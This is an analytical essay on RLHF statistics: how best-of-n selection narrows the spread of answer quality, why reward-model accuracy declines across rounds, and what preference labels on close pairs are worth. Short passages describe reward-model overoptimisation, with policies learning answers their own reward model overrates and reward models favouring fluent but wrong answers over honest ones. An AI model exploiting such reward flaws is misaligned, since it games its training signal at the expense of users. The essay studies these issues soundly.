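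Real prompts do vary this much. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) examines five answers per prompt from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on prompts from two public collections. It reports each prompt's *preference variance*, a measure of how much predicted preferences vary across pairs of the model's answers. The values ranged from near 0 to the maximum of 0.25 in both collections. The same model wrote all the answers, so the differences came from the prompts. A low value could mean that the prompt is so easy that all five answers are good, so hard that all are bad, or so open that the answers are different but about equally good, and the value alone doesn't show which.

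### Learning from the best of four

Developers often train on selected answers instead of reweighting all of them. Until the fourth RLHF version of Llama 2, Meta used only best-of-n sampling followed by fine-tuning on the winners. It drew the samples at each stage from its most recent model. This procedure narrows the spread of scores even when they follow a normal distribution.

Suppose the scores start with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In each round, the policy writes four answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the policy learns to imitate the picks perfectly. After one round, each of the policy's answers is equivalent to the best of four original answers. The best of four of those is equivalent to the best of sixteen original answers, and a third round gives the best of sixty-four. The last column shows the mean that reweighting by e^(tr) would give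 for the same KL divergence.

| Rounds | Mean score | Standard deviation | Typical gap in a pair | KL divergence from the start | Mean under reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.03 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 1.77 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 1.84 | 1.92 |
| 3 | 2.34 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 3.17 | 2.52 |

Both methods give similar average scores, but reweighting leaves the standard deviation at 1 while two rounds of best-of-4 nearly halve it. Reweighting multiplies an answer's probability by a factor that grows without limit as its score rises. Picking one answer out of four can't make any answer more than four times as probable, so the best answers all gain about equally and the upper tail keeps roughly its original shape, while the lower tail almost disappears. People who pick one of a few answers by the Bradley-Terry rule impose a similar limit, which Ferbach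 and colleagues describe as a form of regularization.

Best-of-n sampling and KL-constrained reinforcement learning can produce different spreads of scores, even though several papers prove that the two become equivalent. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves this for simplified language models with no memory of earlier words, and *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) extends the result. In the 2026 paper, equivalence means that the divergence between the two distributions, divided by the length of the answer, goes to zero as answers grow longer and n grows with them. Distributions with different spreads can meet this criterion. With normal scores, the divergence caused by a narrower spread grows only with the logarithm of the length, so it goes to zero when divided by the length.

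Actual training probably narrows the spread in quality less than the table suggests, because fine-tuning imitates the selected answers imperfectly and reward models measure quality imperfectly. Selection reduces only the differences that the reward model detects. Suppose the reward model's scores and quality as people judge it are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.7. After two rounds, the standard deviation of the scores is still 0.54, but that of quality is 0.81.

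Touvron and colleagues at Meta sampled up to 100 answers per prompt and published a plot comparing the highest reward-model score with the median. They treated the difference as the possible gain from training on the best answer. The difference also reflects how spread out the scores are. In a normal distribution, for example, the best of 16 exceeds the median by 1.77 standard deviations on average. A developer could therefore measure the narrowing by drawing the same plot for every version of a policy, with one fixed reward model and fixed prompts.

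### What Anthropic's reward curve implies

Bai and colleagues observed that the reward-model score of a policy rose roughly in proportion to the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. Exponential reweighting of a normal distribution produces exactly this pattern. The mean rises by *t* times the variance, the KL divergence is *t*² times half the variance, and eliminating *t* gives

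$$\text{gain in mean score} = \sigma\sqrt{2\,\text{KL}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation. The straight line is therefore what a constant spread would produce, which would mean that Anthropic's pairs didn't grow closer during a run.

The straight line rules out some alternatives. It would have flattened if the policy had been close to a ceiling, as in the earlier example with the exponential shortfall, where the gain per unit of √KL falls from 1.14 at a divergence of 0.19 to 0.69 at a divergence of 1.84. A heavy upper tail would have bent it upward. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) proves that the square-root relation is an upper limit when the tails of the scores are no heavier than a normal distribution's. This supports a guess by Bai and colleagues that their line might be an upper bound. With somewhat heavier tails, the limit has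 an extra term proportional to the KL divergence.

But the line can also be straight when the spread falls a lot. In the best-of-4 example, dividing the mean by √KL gives 1.29, 1.30 and 1.32 over the three rounds. With any noise, a plot of the mean against √KL would look straight, even though the standard deviation falls by more than half. Bai and colleagues remarked that their training curves behaved much like best-of-n sampling from the initial model, so this is a realistic possibility.

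Their own explanation of the straight line doesn't involve the spread. For a small change to the policy, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change, while the reward grows in proportion to it because no earlier training had optimized the starting policy for reward. The reward therefore rises linearly with the square root of the KL divergence at first. This holds for almost any distribution of scores, so the spread can be inferred from the line only once the changes are large. They took the length of their straight section as a sign that most of RLHF stays in the region of small changes, and they speculated that training in this region mainly makes the model more likely to do things it could already do. If training instead teaches a new skill, answers that were practically out of reach become possible, and the spread on difficult prompts may widen.

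The size of the changes is another reason for caution. At a divergence of 25 nats, the figure that Ye and colleagues read from Anthropic's paper, a constant spread would put the policy's average answer seven standard deviations above the original average. The starting model would write something that good about once in a trillion samples, so no one can check by sampling whether the scores still follow a normal distribution that far out. The curves also average over prompts, which could hide narrowing on easy prompts if the gap widens on difficult ones.

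Measuring a second KL divergence would make a better test. According to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), the exact gain from optimal training depends on the sum of two divergences: the policy's divergence from the starting model and the starting model's divergence from the policy. The two are equal if the spread of scores stays constant. If the spread shrinks, the second is larger, because training has made the starting model's weaker answers very improbable. For one round of best-of-4, the first is 0.64 and the second is 1.61. Bai and colleagues reported only the first. To estimate the second, a developer would sample answers from the starting model and compare the probabilities the two models assign to them, although a few very improbable answers could make the estimate noisy.

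### Similar wording and similar quality

Preference training also reduces the variety of a policy's answers, and researchers often give this as the reason that pairs grow closer. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how close the pairs became when a policy graded its own answers and trained by DPO on the best and worst. Over four rounds with Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine similarity between the model's final-layer features for the chosen and rejected answers rose rapidly, and the gap between the scores that another model gave them shrank ninefold. Wang and colleagues attribute this convergence to the loss of diversity after reinforcement learning.

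Their measurements show that the two changes happened together, but not which one caused the other. The model's internal features probably reflect quality as well as wording, so two differently worded answers could have more similar features because both had become good.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found signs of the same loss of variety in a simulation that used a large reward model in place of human annotators. Over four rounds, they compared policies that restarted from the original model each time with policies that continued from the previous round. In the continuing policies, entropy (a measure of how varied a model's outputs are) fell, and the average score from the large reward model never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. The restarting policies kept improving. However, the continuing policies had also overoptimized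 in the second round and failed to recover, so lost variety may not be the whole explanation.

A policy automatically loses some variety as it moves away from the starting model. If the starting model could write N answers, all equally probable, its entropy is ln N, and after training it is ln N minus the KL divergence. Two rounds of best-of-4 produce a KL divergence of 1.84 nats, which is like having about a sixth as many answers to choose from. At 25 nats, hardly any would remain. This holds for any distribution of scores, including the normal distribution whose spread never changes, so a policy can lose nearly all of its variety while its pairs remain just as far apart in quality.

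Quality can also converge while wording stays varied. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if the starting model gives some probability to the best-scoring outputs, retraining indefinitely on the outputs people pick leaves only those best-scoring outputs, in the same relative proportions as at the start. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) describes the same end point under the same condition. If a thousand different poems tie for the highest score, the final policy still writes all thousand, and any two it writes have equal scores.

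Similar wording does not guarantee similar quality. Two solutions to an accounting problem can match except for one digit that makes one of them wrong. But identical answers have the same quality, so the gap must close once a policy mostly repeats itself. A policy reaches this point quickly on short factual prompts. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) uses "What is the capital of France?" as an example of a prompt with little variety in its answers. On such prompts, the standard formula greatly overestimates how far best-of-n sampling moves the policy, because drawing more answers mostly yields more copies.

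Evidence from Anthropic also suggests that a narrower output distribution can remain useful. Bai and colleagues tested a 52-billion-parameter code model on programming problems before and after RLHF training, counting a problem as solved if any of up to 100 attempts passed. With sampling settings tuned for each model, the RLHF model stayed ahead at every number of attempts, although the improvement was modest. If training had made its attempts nearly identical, it should have lost this advantage as the number of attempts grew.

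The penalty doesn't guarantee that variety survives. Anthropic set it at 0.001, and at the exact optimum for that value, an answer that scored just 0.01 higher than another would gain 22,000 times as much probability, which would remove nearly all the variety. Training stopped well before that point, and Bai and colleagues thought the penalty might be completely unnecessary. When the penalty is weak, the remaining variety depends mainly on how long developers train.

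Raising the sampling temperature can restore some of the variety. Touvron and colleagues looked for the temperature at which the best of many samples scored highest. For their RLHF model, this was 1.2 to 1.3 with 10 to 100 samples, and they concluded that developers must readjust the temperature as training proceeds. But a higher temperature widens the gap partly by producing worse answers. If an annotator's pairs become easier to judge only because one answer contains more mistakes, the policy hasn't become better at writing a wide range of good answers.

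### Pairs from successive checkpoints

Some developers pair an answer from the current policy with one from its predecessor, as Meta did for Llama 2. The average squared score gap in such a pair is the sum of the two policies' score variances plus the square of the improvement in mean score. This average shrinks when gains per round diminish and when each policy's answers become more alike in score.

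In the best-of-4 example, the mean rises by 1.03 in the first round, 0.74 in the second and 0.58 in the third. The typical gap between an answer from the new policy and one from the old policy falls from 1.60 to 1.15 and then to 0.91. These gaps are wider than those between two answers from the same policy, but they shrink nearly as fast. The smaller spread and the smaller gains are linked, because under reweighting the improvement over a round equals the variance accumulated during that round. A policy with a smaller spread therefore gains less from the same amount of training, and its successor is closer to it.

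The improvement can also shrink while the spread stays the same. Wolf and colleagues found that gains diminished after three rounds for most methods. In their most robust setup, each policy restarted from the original model and each reward model trained on all the labels so far. Later reward models matched the stand-in annotator more closely, so each new one had fewer errors left to correct, and successive policies became more alike. The study used a small policy of 410 million parameters and didn't measure the gap within pairs, so it is evidence only that the improvement shrinks. If the spread within each policy had stayed constant, the gap between successive policies would have fallen only as far as the ordinary on-policy gap.

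A developer can keep the gap from narrowing by always using the original model for one side of the comparison. In the best-of-4 example, the typical gap between the latest policy and the original grows from 1.60 after one round to 2.10 after two and 2.59 after three. In a variant of this method, Wang and colleagues take the rejected answer from the original model whenever that model's worst answer scores below the current policy's worst. This keeps the chosen and rejected answers apart in quality as the policy improves.

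## Why measured reward-model accuracy falls

When the answers in each pair grow closer in quality, reward-model accuracy falls even if the model ranks answers as well as before. People choose partly at random between nearly equal answers, and no model can predict the random part of their choices. Accuracy also falls when a reward model ranks answers badly because they are unlike those in its training data. A developer should collect fresh labels or train a larger model if the reward model is weak, but may not need to fix anything if the test has become harder.

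Anthropic tested one final reward model on pairs from three stages of the project and measured accuracies of 74%, 70% and 67%. The model didn't change between measurements, so it can't have deteriorated. It could have been weaker on the later answers, or the later pairs could have been harder for any model.

### The accuracy ceiling

Imagine a perfect reward model, whose scores are the true Bradley-Terry scores. It always ranks the better answer of a pair higher. A person picks that answer with probability σ(|d|), where *d* is the score difference, so the model counts as correct that share of the time. The average over all pairs in a test set is the *accuracy ceiling*:

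$$\text{accuracy ceiling} = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(|r(A) - r(B)|)\big]$$

If every pair has a gap of 2, the accuracy ceiling is 88%. It falls to 73% at a gap of 1, 62% at 0.5, and 55% at 0.2. The curve flattens as the gap grows, so uneven gaps lower the ceiling even when the average gap is the same. If half the pairs in a test set have a gap of 0 and half have a gap of 2, the ceiling is 69%, four points lower than if every gap is 1.

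In the best-of-4 example from the previous section, a perfect reward model can lose more than eight points of accuracy while the policy improves a great deal. If the starting scores are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the accuracy ceiling is about 73%. After two rounds, the standard deviation is 0.54 and the ceiling is about 64%.

The effect is starker when answers are either right or wrong. Suppose people always pick the right answer over a wrong one and choose at random in ties, where both answers are right or both are wrong. A perfect reward model then has an accuracy of 1/2 + p(1 − p), where *p* is the policy's success rate. This is 75% at p = 0.5, 59% at p = 0.9 and 51% at p = 0.99. If the developer discards ties, the same model scores 100% at every one of these success rates. Accuracies are therefore comparable only if developers handled ties the same way.

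The ceiling is usually higher than the rate at which two people agree, because both people choose with some randomness and a perfect model doesn't. If each person picks the better answer with probability *c*, they agree with probability c² + (1 − c)². At c = 0.8, for example, they agree only 68% of the time, though the ceiling is 80%. If two people with the same underlying preferences agree on a share *a* of pairs, the ceiling is between *a* and (1 + √(2a − 1))/2, however the quality gaps vary across pairs.

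Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers about 63% of the time, which puts the ceiling on accuracy between 63% and 75%. The accuracies of 74% and 70% on the earlier sets are already in the upper part of that range, which would suggest that little room remained for a better reward model. However, the two groups may have wanted different things, which would lower their agreement without making the crowdworkers any harder to predict. The comparison also covered only about 320 examples, and Bai and colleagues suspected the sample was poor because their reward models were several points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

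### What Anthropic's figures imply about the gap

An accuracy's *equal-gap equivalent* is the score difference at which a perfect reward model would reach that accuracy if every pair had the same difference. It equals ln(a/(1 − a)), where *a* is now the accuracy. This gives the 1.05 and 0.71 already quoted for Anthropic's base and weekly sets, and 0.85 for the best-of-n set in between.

The conversion assumes that gaps are equal within each set, that the reward model is perfect, and that crowdworkers followed the Bradley-Terry formula with the same amount of randomness throughout. If the reward model makes errors, the true gaps are wider than these figures.

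The same accuracies also fit a story in which the gap never narrowed. If a reward model picks the better answer with probability *q*, and the ceiling on those pairs is *c*, its accuracy is

$$qc + (1 - q)(1 - c)$$

Suppose the ceiling was 80% on all three sets. Accuracies of 74%, 70% and 67% would then mean that the reward model ranked the better answer higher 90%, 83% and 78% of the time, so its ranking got worse while the pairs stayed equally close in quality. One accuracy per set can't distinguish this case from one in which the ranking was perfect and the quality gaps shrank.

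Some evidence suggests that real reward models fall short of the ceiling. When Touvron and colleagues trained reward models of several sizes on growing amounts of Llama 2 data, larger models and more data both generally improved accuracy, and the gains hadn't levelled off. Models already at the ceiling could not have improved. Bai and colleagues' fitted formula for helpfulness data likewise predicts that a reward model ten times as large would be about 1.6 points more accurate. The perfect-model assumption is therefore false, and the question is whether the shortfall was larger on the later sets.

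### Accuracy by preference strength

Meta's annotators rated how much better the chosen answer was, so Touvron and colleagues could report accuracy separately for each rating. They tested two reward models on the same helpfulness pairs, one trained mainly for helpfulness and the other mainly for safety.

| Annotator's rating | Helpfulness reward model | Its equal-gap equivalent | Safety reward model |
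|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 1.43 | 64.6% |
| Better | 67.5% | 0.73 | 57.5% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 0.44 | 53.8% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.7% | 0.19 | 52.2% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 0.54 | 56.2% |

When annotators' preference was weakest, even the helpfulness model did little better than guessing. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to annotators' subjectivity and their reliance on nuanced details. They also report that annotators agreed less often when the answers were similar.

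A change in the mix of ratings can therefore lower average accuracy even if the reward model stays the same. Suppose an early batch is 30% "significantly better", 35% "better", 25% "slightly better" and 10% "negligibly better / unsure", while the shares in a late batch are 10%, 25%, 30% and 35%. These shares are invented, but they shift in the direction Meta reported. If the helpfulness model's accuracy at each rating stays fixed, its average accuracy drops from 68.5% to 62.4%.

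That fall of about six points is nearly as large as Anthropic's seven, but Anthropic had dropped the weakest preferences. Without the lowest rating, the averages for the two invented batches are 70.1% and 66.5%, a fall of 3.6 points. The mix of preference strengths would have to shift considerably more than it does here to explain Anthropic's whole decline, unless Anthropic's accuracy varied more steeply with preference strength than Meta's did. There is therefore reason to suspect that the reward model was also somewhat weaker on the later answers.

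The 63.2% accuracy of Meta's reward model is an average over batches that changed over time. Meta held out 1,000 test examples from each weekly batch, so the small early batches could count as much as the large late ones, in which strong preferences were rarer. The model's accuracy on a typical pair that Meta collected was therefore probably lower than 63.2%.

The safety model shows how a weaker reward model performs on the same test. Its accuracy was lower than the helpfulness model's by 16 points on "significantly better" pairs, 10 on "better", 7 on "slightly better" and only 2.5 on pairs with the weakest preferences. The formula for an imperfect model predicts this pattern, because ranking mistakes barely reduce accuracy when people's choices are nearly random. If average accuracy falls while accuracy on "significantly better" pairs stays near 81%, the mix of pairs has probably changed.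 If accuracy on those pairs falls too, the reward model is probably the problem. The safety model is an extreme case, and a reward model trained on slightly outdated answers would lose much less accuracy.

A rating isn't quite the fixed measure of the quality gap assumed above, because the annotator who gave it also made the choice that the reward model had to predict. A careless annotator can choose the worse response and rate it "significantly better", and then even a perfect model is marked wrong.

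The GPT-4 check in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* gives a rough idea of how often such mistakes happen in Anthropic's released data. Among the 500 validation pairs where the reward models gave the crowdworker's choice the largest lead, GPT-4 agreed with the crowdworker 95.6% of the time. Where the lead was near zero, agreement was 54.4%, close to Meta's figure for its weakest ratings. Among the 500 pairs where the reward models most strongly favoured the rejected answer, agreement was only 16.4%.

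In one of the bad pairs, someone asked how to study efficiently for a test, and the crowdworker preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of sensible advice. The score difference was −5.86, so under the Bradley-Terry formula about three people in a thousand would make that choice. Slips like this lower the accuracy of any reward model. If 5% of choices were careless coin tosses, the highest possible accuracy on pairs with a gap of 2 would drop from 88% to 86%. But for carelessness to make accuracy decline from round to round, it would have to become more common.

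### Training with a margin

If a reward model ignores how strongly people preferred an answer, it wastes information that might improve its accuracy. Touvron and colleagues tried to use this information by subtracting a margin *m* from the chosen answer's lead in the loss:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(w) - r(l) - m\big)$$

With a margin of 1, a chosen answer that scores 1 higher than the rejected answer has the same loss as a tie would have without the margin, so training pushes the scores further apart. The team tested a small set of margins (1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, from the strongest rating to the weakest) and a large set (3, 2, 1 and 0).

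| Loss | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small margins | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large margins | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The margins gained up to 1.6 points on the most distinct pairs. On the weakest, the small margins gained half a point and the large ones lost 0.2. Accuracy measured on 5,000 pairs has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the changes on the weakest pairs could easily be noise. (Testing all three models on the same pairs reduces this error, but by an unknown amount.)

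One would expect this if accuracy on the weakest pairs is close to its ceiling. The experiment doesn't establish that it is, because both sets of margins gave those pairs a margin of 0. Their loss function didn't change, so any change in accuracy on them had to come indirectly from what the model learned on other pairs.

Margins also distort the scores. Touvron and colleagues found that the reward model gave more extreme scores, which tended to split into two groups, and that larger margins made this worse. The scores then no longer measure the quality gap, because the margin inflates the differences between them. If 73% of people prefer one answer, training with the ordinary loss gives a score difference of 1. With a margin of 1 on every such comparison, the difference is about 1.65, which corresponds to 84% under the Bradley-Terry formula. A developer who uses a margin-trained model's scores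 to track the quality gap will therefore overstate it, but equal-gap equivalents calculated from accuracy are unaffected.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that this use of preference strength hasn't become standard practice. Most developers still record only which answer was preferred. Meta itself removed the margin for Llama 3 after finding that it helped less as the data grew.

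### High-scoring pairs

Bai and colleagues expected accuracy to fall as answers improved and gave three possible explanations. Distinguishing more sophisticated answers may require a more capable reward model. Very good answers were rare in the training data, so the reward model had few examples to learn from. And two answers that both score highly will have similar scores, which makes them hard to tell apart. Only this last explanation makes the test itself harder, while the first two are limits of the reward model that more parameters or data could reduce.

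To test the effect of high scores, the team kept only the comparisons in which both answers scored above some threshold, and then raised the threshold. Accuracy fell as the threshold rose, for reward models of various sizes. (The researchers shifted each model's scores to have the same average so that one threshold meant the same thing for all of them.)

Measured accuracy would fall even with a perfect reward model. If scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the typical gap between two random answers is 1.41. The gap shrinks to 0.85 when both answers are above average, and to 0.63 when both are more than one standard deviation above it. Selecting high scorers therefore leaves pairs that are closer together, which lowers the highest accuracy a reward model can reach against noisy labels.

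The selection also uses the reward model's own scores, so an answer can pass the threshold because it is good or because the model overrates it. As the threshold rises, differences in quality shrink faster than differences caused by scoring errors, and the scores become a poorer guide to which answer is better. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that their test combines all three effects. The experiment supports the claim that pairs of highly rated answers are harder to judge, but it can't show how much of the difficulty a better model would remove.

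A subtle difference between two answers can still be a large gap in quality. Bai and colleagues tested their reward models on a pair of answers to a question about how US presidential elections work. One answer admits that it doesn't know, and the other is a fluent explanation with errors, such as a wrong number of electors. The researchers considered the honest answer better, but the reward models strongly preferred the fluent one. A person who checks the facts may also find the honest answer much better, while a crowdworker who doesn't may find it much worse. Anthropic didn't expect crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and the crowdworkers often preferred answers with links that didn't work. The accuracy ceiling depends on how predictable people's choices are, so it can be high even when those choices are bad.

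Calibration can help distinguish a drop in accuracy caused by closer answers from one caused by a weaker reward model. A reward model is calibrated if its score differences match how often people agree with it. If the answers merely grew closer, more pairs would have small score differences, but people would agree with the model just as often at each difference. Bai and colleagues reported that their reward models became less calibrated at higher scores, which closeness alone wouldn't cause. However, the plot they cite groups pairs by score difference, and a large difference doesn't imply that either score was high, so the plot supports the claim only indirectly.

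A calibrated reward model can still be weak. A model that gave every answer the same score would predict 50% for every pair. If test pairs were presented in random order, that prediction would be calibrated, because people would choose the first answer half the time. Small score differences may mean that the answers are nearly equal or that the model fails to detect how they differ.

### When the reward model is at fault

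Some experiments isolate weakness in the reward model. Bai and colleagues split their comparison data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained a policy on one model's scores and scored its answers with both. The two scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training scored the policy higher than the other did. Closer pairs can't explain this, because narrower quality gaps wouldn't make either model overrate the policy's average answer. The policy had learned to give answers that the reward model it was trained on overrated. With larger reward models, the scores agreed for longer.

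The reward model overestimated the policy's progress, partly because it had scored single answers to existing conversations. Scoring the crowdworkers' actual conversations instead removed a significant part of the overestimate. Using the reward model's simple choices in place of its scores made little difference, and those choices still didn't match the crowdworkers', so some of the overestimate came from real misjudgement.

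This is evidence of *distribution shift*, a change in the kind of data a model receives, but the conversations changed as well as the answers. The analysis also concerns how much better one policy is than another. It doesn't establish that distribution shift caused the fall in accuracy from 74% to 67%, since that fall was measured on pairs from the same conversations in which crowdworkers made their choices.

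The clearest evidence comes from experiments that removed the randomness in human judgments. In *D2PO*, Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) replaced annotators with known scoring rules. In one task, an answer earned a point for each of 30 chosen words it contained. They trained a reward model on 50,000 comparisons, left it unchanged while the policy trained on its preferences, and tested it on pairs from the current policy after discarding ties. Its accuracy generally fell, at some points to about 50%.

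Here the accuracy ceiling was 100% at every stage, because the scoring rule always preferred the better answer. In the word task, the better answer also had to contain at least one more of the chosen words, so the gaps couldn't become arbitrarily small. An imperfect model still makes more mistakes when gaps are small, so closer pairs could have contributed to the fall in accuracy. But Singhal and colleagues also tested a reward model that they kept updating with new comparisons. It held its accuracy on the changing answers, and sometimes improved, while the model they had stopped updating generally did worse. Both judged the same answers, so the difference must have come from the models.

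These tasks were artificial, and most of the policies had only 125 million parameters. In a more realistic test, Singhal and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter policy and a strong public reward model in place of human judges. The updated reward model again beat the fixed one, but by less and mainly earlier in training. A fixed reward model can therefore lose much of its accuracy for reasons unrelated to noisy labels, though the size of the loss in a large chat model is uncertain.

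*Secrets of RLHF* reports a related problem. Its reward model gave similar scores to several answers sampled from a policy that had moved away from the original. The paper measures this with the average of σ(|score difference|) over pairs of answers, which is the accuracy-ceiling formula applied to the reward model's own scores. *Secrets of RLHF* interprets a low value as a loss of the reward model's ability to distinguish answers, but the value would also be low if the answers had become equally good.

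To fix this, they trained the reward model on the original preferences while favouring updates that widened score differences on the new answers. The differences widened and, after three rounds, the policy was better. In human comparisons on helpfulness prompts, it won 67% of comparisons against a policy from ordinary training, lost 5% and tied the rest. At least some of the differences that the original reward model missed were probably real, since a policy can't improve by training on differences that don't exist. Extra rounds of training may account for part of the improvement.

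A reward can stay reliable as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a policy with a judge that estimates how likely an answer is to be right, and checked 25,600 of the policy's answers per run against an answer key that the judge hadn't seen. Over 100 training steps, the judge's average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the share of answers that were correct. Questions with definite answers are an easier case than chat, which has no answer key.

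### How to separate the causes

The simplest check is to test each new reward model on a fixed set of old comparisons. If it scores lower than its predecessor on pairs from the first round, it has become worse at judging them, because the pairs haven't changed. If it scores the same, it could still be weak on new answers. It also helps to test the old model on the new pairs. If the old model does much worse than the new one there, as in Singhal and colleagues' experiment, fresh training data matters. If both models' scores fall by a similar amount, the new pairs are probably harder.

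Developers also need to hold the prompts and judges fixed. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) did this by giving the same validation prompts to two Llama 3 models, one before and one after iterative DPO, and asking GPT-4 to choose between the answers in each pair. The paper used this test to compare ways of training reward models, and found that a separate reward model did better than scores derived from a DPO policy. The same design could show how much accuracy falls when only the answers improve. It would remove two of the confounders in Meta's record, harder prompts and new annotators, but the later answers could still be both unfamiliar to the reward model and closer in quality.

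Collecting many human labels for each pair gives a direct estimate of closeness. The share of people who choose the more popular answer estimates σ(|d|) for that pair, and the average over pairs estimates the ceiling on accuracy. The gap between this ceiling and 100% is the *Bayes error*, the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) proves that averaging the exact choice probabilities in this way gives an unbiased estimate of the Bayes error without training a classifier.

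With few labels per pair, however, the estimate is biased. If people are evenly split on a pair, two labels will agree half the time and make the pair look unanimous, so the average majority share is 75% when it should be 50%. With ten labels it is still 62%. A developer who used two labels per pair would overestimate the ceiling and blame the reward model for errors that no model could avoid. The 2022 paper corrects for this noise when an extra signal identifies which option is truly more likely. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) studies the bias from small numbers of labels and warns that probabilities supplied by people or language models can be systematically distorted, so asking a model for its confidence doesn't avoid the problem.

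A developer can also use repeated labels to compare accuracy at matched quality gaps, by grouping each round's pairs by how often people agreed and measuring reward-model accuracy within each group. If accuracy at a given level of agreement stays constant over the rounds, a changing mix of pairs explains the overall fall. If it drops, the reward model has become less reliable on pairs that people find just as easy to judge. The labels used for grouping should be different from those used to score the reward model, or the same random choices will affect both. Grouping by the reward model's scores would require fewer human labels, but pairs whose quality gaps it can't detect would end up in the wrong group.

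*Calibrated Decision Rewards* comes close to a matched comparison for questions with an answer key. It sorts groups of the policy's answers to the same question by how many are correct, then compares two judges at each level of difficulty. When a group contained one correct answer, the calibrated judge ranked it highest 59.3% of the time and the standard judge 52.3%, compared with 12.5% by chance. The calibrated judge did better at every level, so an easier mix of questions can't explain its advantage.

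For chat models, with accuracies near 68%, detecting a three-point difference between two rounds at about two standard errors takes roughly 2,000 test pairs per round in each group. With four groups and ten labels per pair, each round would need 80,000 judgements, nearly four times the number of helpfulness comparisons in Anthropic's whole weekly set. Developers could reduce the number of judgements by concentrating on pairs that people find easy, where a weak reward model loses the most accuracy.

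## What a label on a close pair is worth

Human labels are expensive, so developers need to know the *label value*, which is how much one more preference label improves the reward model or the policy. The Bradley-Terry model gives two ways to calculate it, with conflicting results for close pairs. A label gives the most information about the score difference when the two answers are equally good, but choosing the answer it prefers then brings no improvement. Experiments on which pairs to train on also have conflicting results, partly because researchers have measured the quality gap in different ways.

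### Information and gain

Suppose one answer scores *d* higher than the other, so that people choose it with probability p = σ(d). *Fisher information* measures how much an observation reveals about an unknown quantity. For one label on this pair, it is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the answers are equal and 0.105 when the gap is 2. With 100 labels, the standard error of the estimated gap is 0.20 when the true gap is near zero and 0.31 when it is 2. Reducing the error to 0.20 at a gap of 2 would take about 240 labels. When nearly everyone prefers one answer, another vote for it reveals little about whether the gap is 2 or 3. Researchers in *active learning*, the study of which examples to label, often use this argument to recommend labelling whatever a model is least sure about.

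Developers want better answers, though, and don't usually care about the exact size of the gap. Suppose the policy learns to give the answer the annotator chose instead of one picked at random from the pair. The better answer is d/2 above the pair's average and the worse one is d/2 below it, so the expected gain is

$$G = p\cdot\frac{d}{2} - (1-p)\cdot\frac{d}{2} = d\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right) \approx \frac{d^2}{4} \quad \text{for small } d$$

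Halving a small gap quarters the gain, because the label is right less often and matters less when it is right.

| Gap *d* | Chance that a label picks the better answer | Information per label | Gain from following one label | Votes needed to find the better answer with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.248 | 0.010 | about 270 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.235 | 0.061 | about 42 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.23 | about 10 |
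| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 0.76 | 3 |

The last column assumes independent votes and a simple majority. A developer with 270 votes on a pair with a gap of 0.2 would nearly always pick the better answer, but would gain only 0.09. A single label on a pair with a gap of 2 yields more than eight times as much.

The gain formula counts only the pair the annotator saw, but a reward model applies what it learns from one pair to every answer it scores. This could make close pairs more valuable, depending on why the answers are close. Suppose two answers differ only in how many factual errors they contain, and the reward model is learning how much weight people give to errors. A label's information about that weight, relative to the weight's size, is d²p(1 − p). For small gaps this is about d²/4, so halving the gap also quarters the information. The information is 0.010 at a gap of 0.2 and 0.42 at a gap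 of 2, and it peaks at a gap of about 2.4, where 92% of people agree.

Two answers can also be close in quality because large differences cancel out. One might be accurate but curt, and the other friendly and thorough with a small mistake. This pair is worth labelling however small the gap, because the answers differ a lot in accuracy and tone, and the label helps show how people trade one against the other. But as a policy loses variety, its answers tend to be close because they are alike.

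### How annotators judge close pairs

The vote counts in the table assume that each vote is an independent draw from the Bradley-Terry probability, but real judges are less regular. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people to compare two answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer in 34 of the 46 pairs (74%) where they had first rated one answer "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (59%) where they had rated it "slightly better".

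The numbers are small, and the difference of 15 points is only about 1.4 times its standard error. Participants could also call two answers about the same, so some of those who didn't repeat a choice may have moved to a tie instead of reversing it. If nobody did, the repeat rates would imply that a person making a "slight" choice had about a 71% chance of making it each time, and a person making a "much better" choice about 85%, so even strong preferences would be uncertain. The researchers selected pairs with substantial differences, so people might be less consistent on two answers from one policy. Of the 673 judgements in which participants preferred one answer, the researchers dropped the slight preferences and kept only the 291 clear ones.

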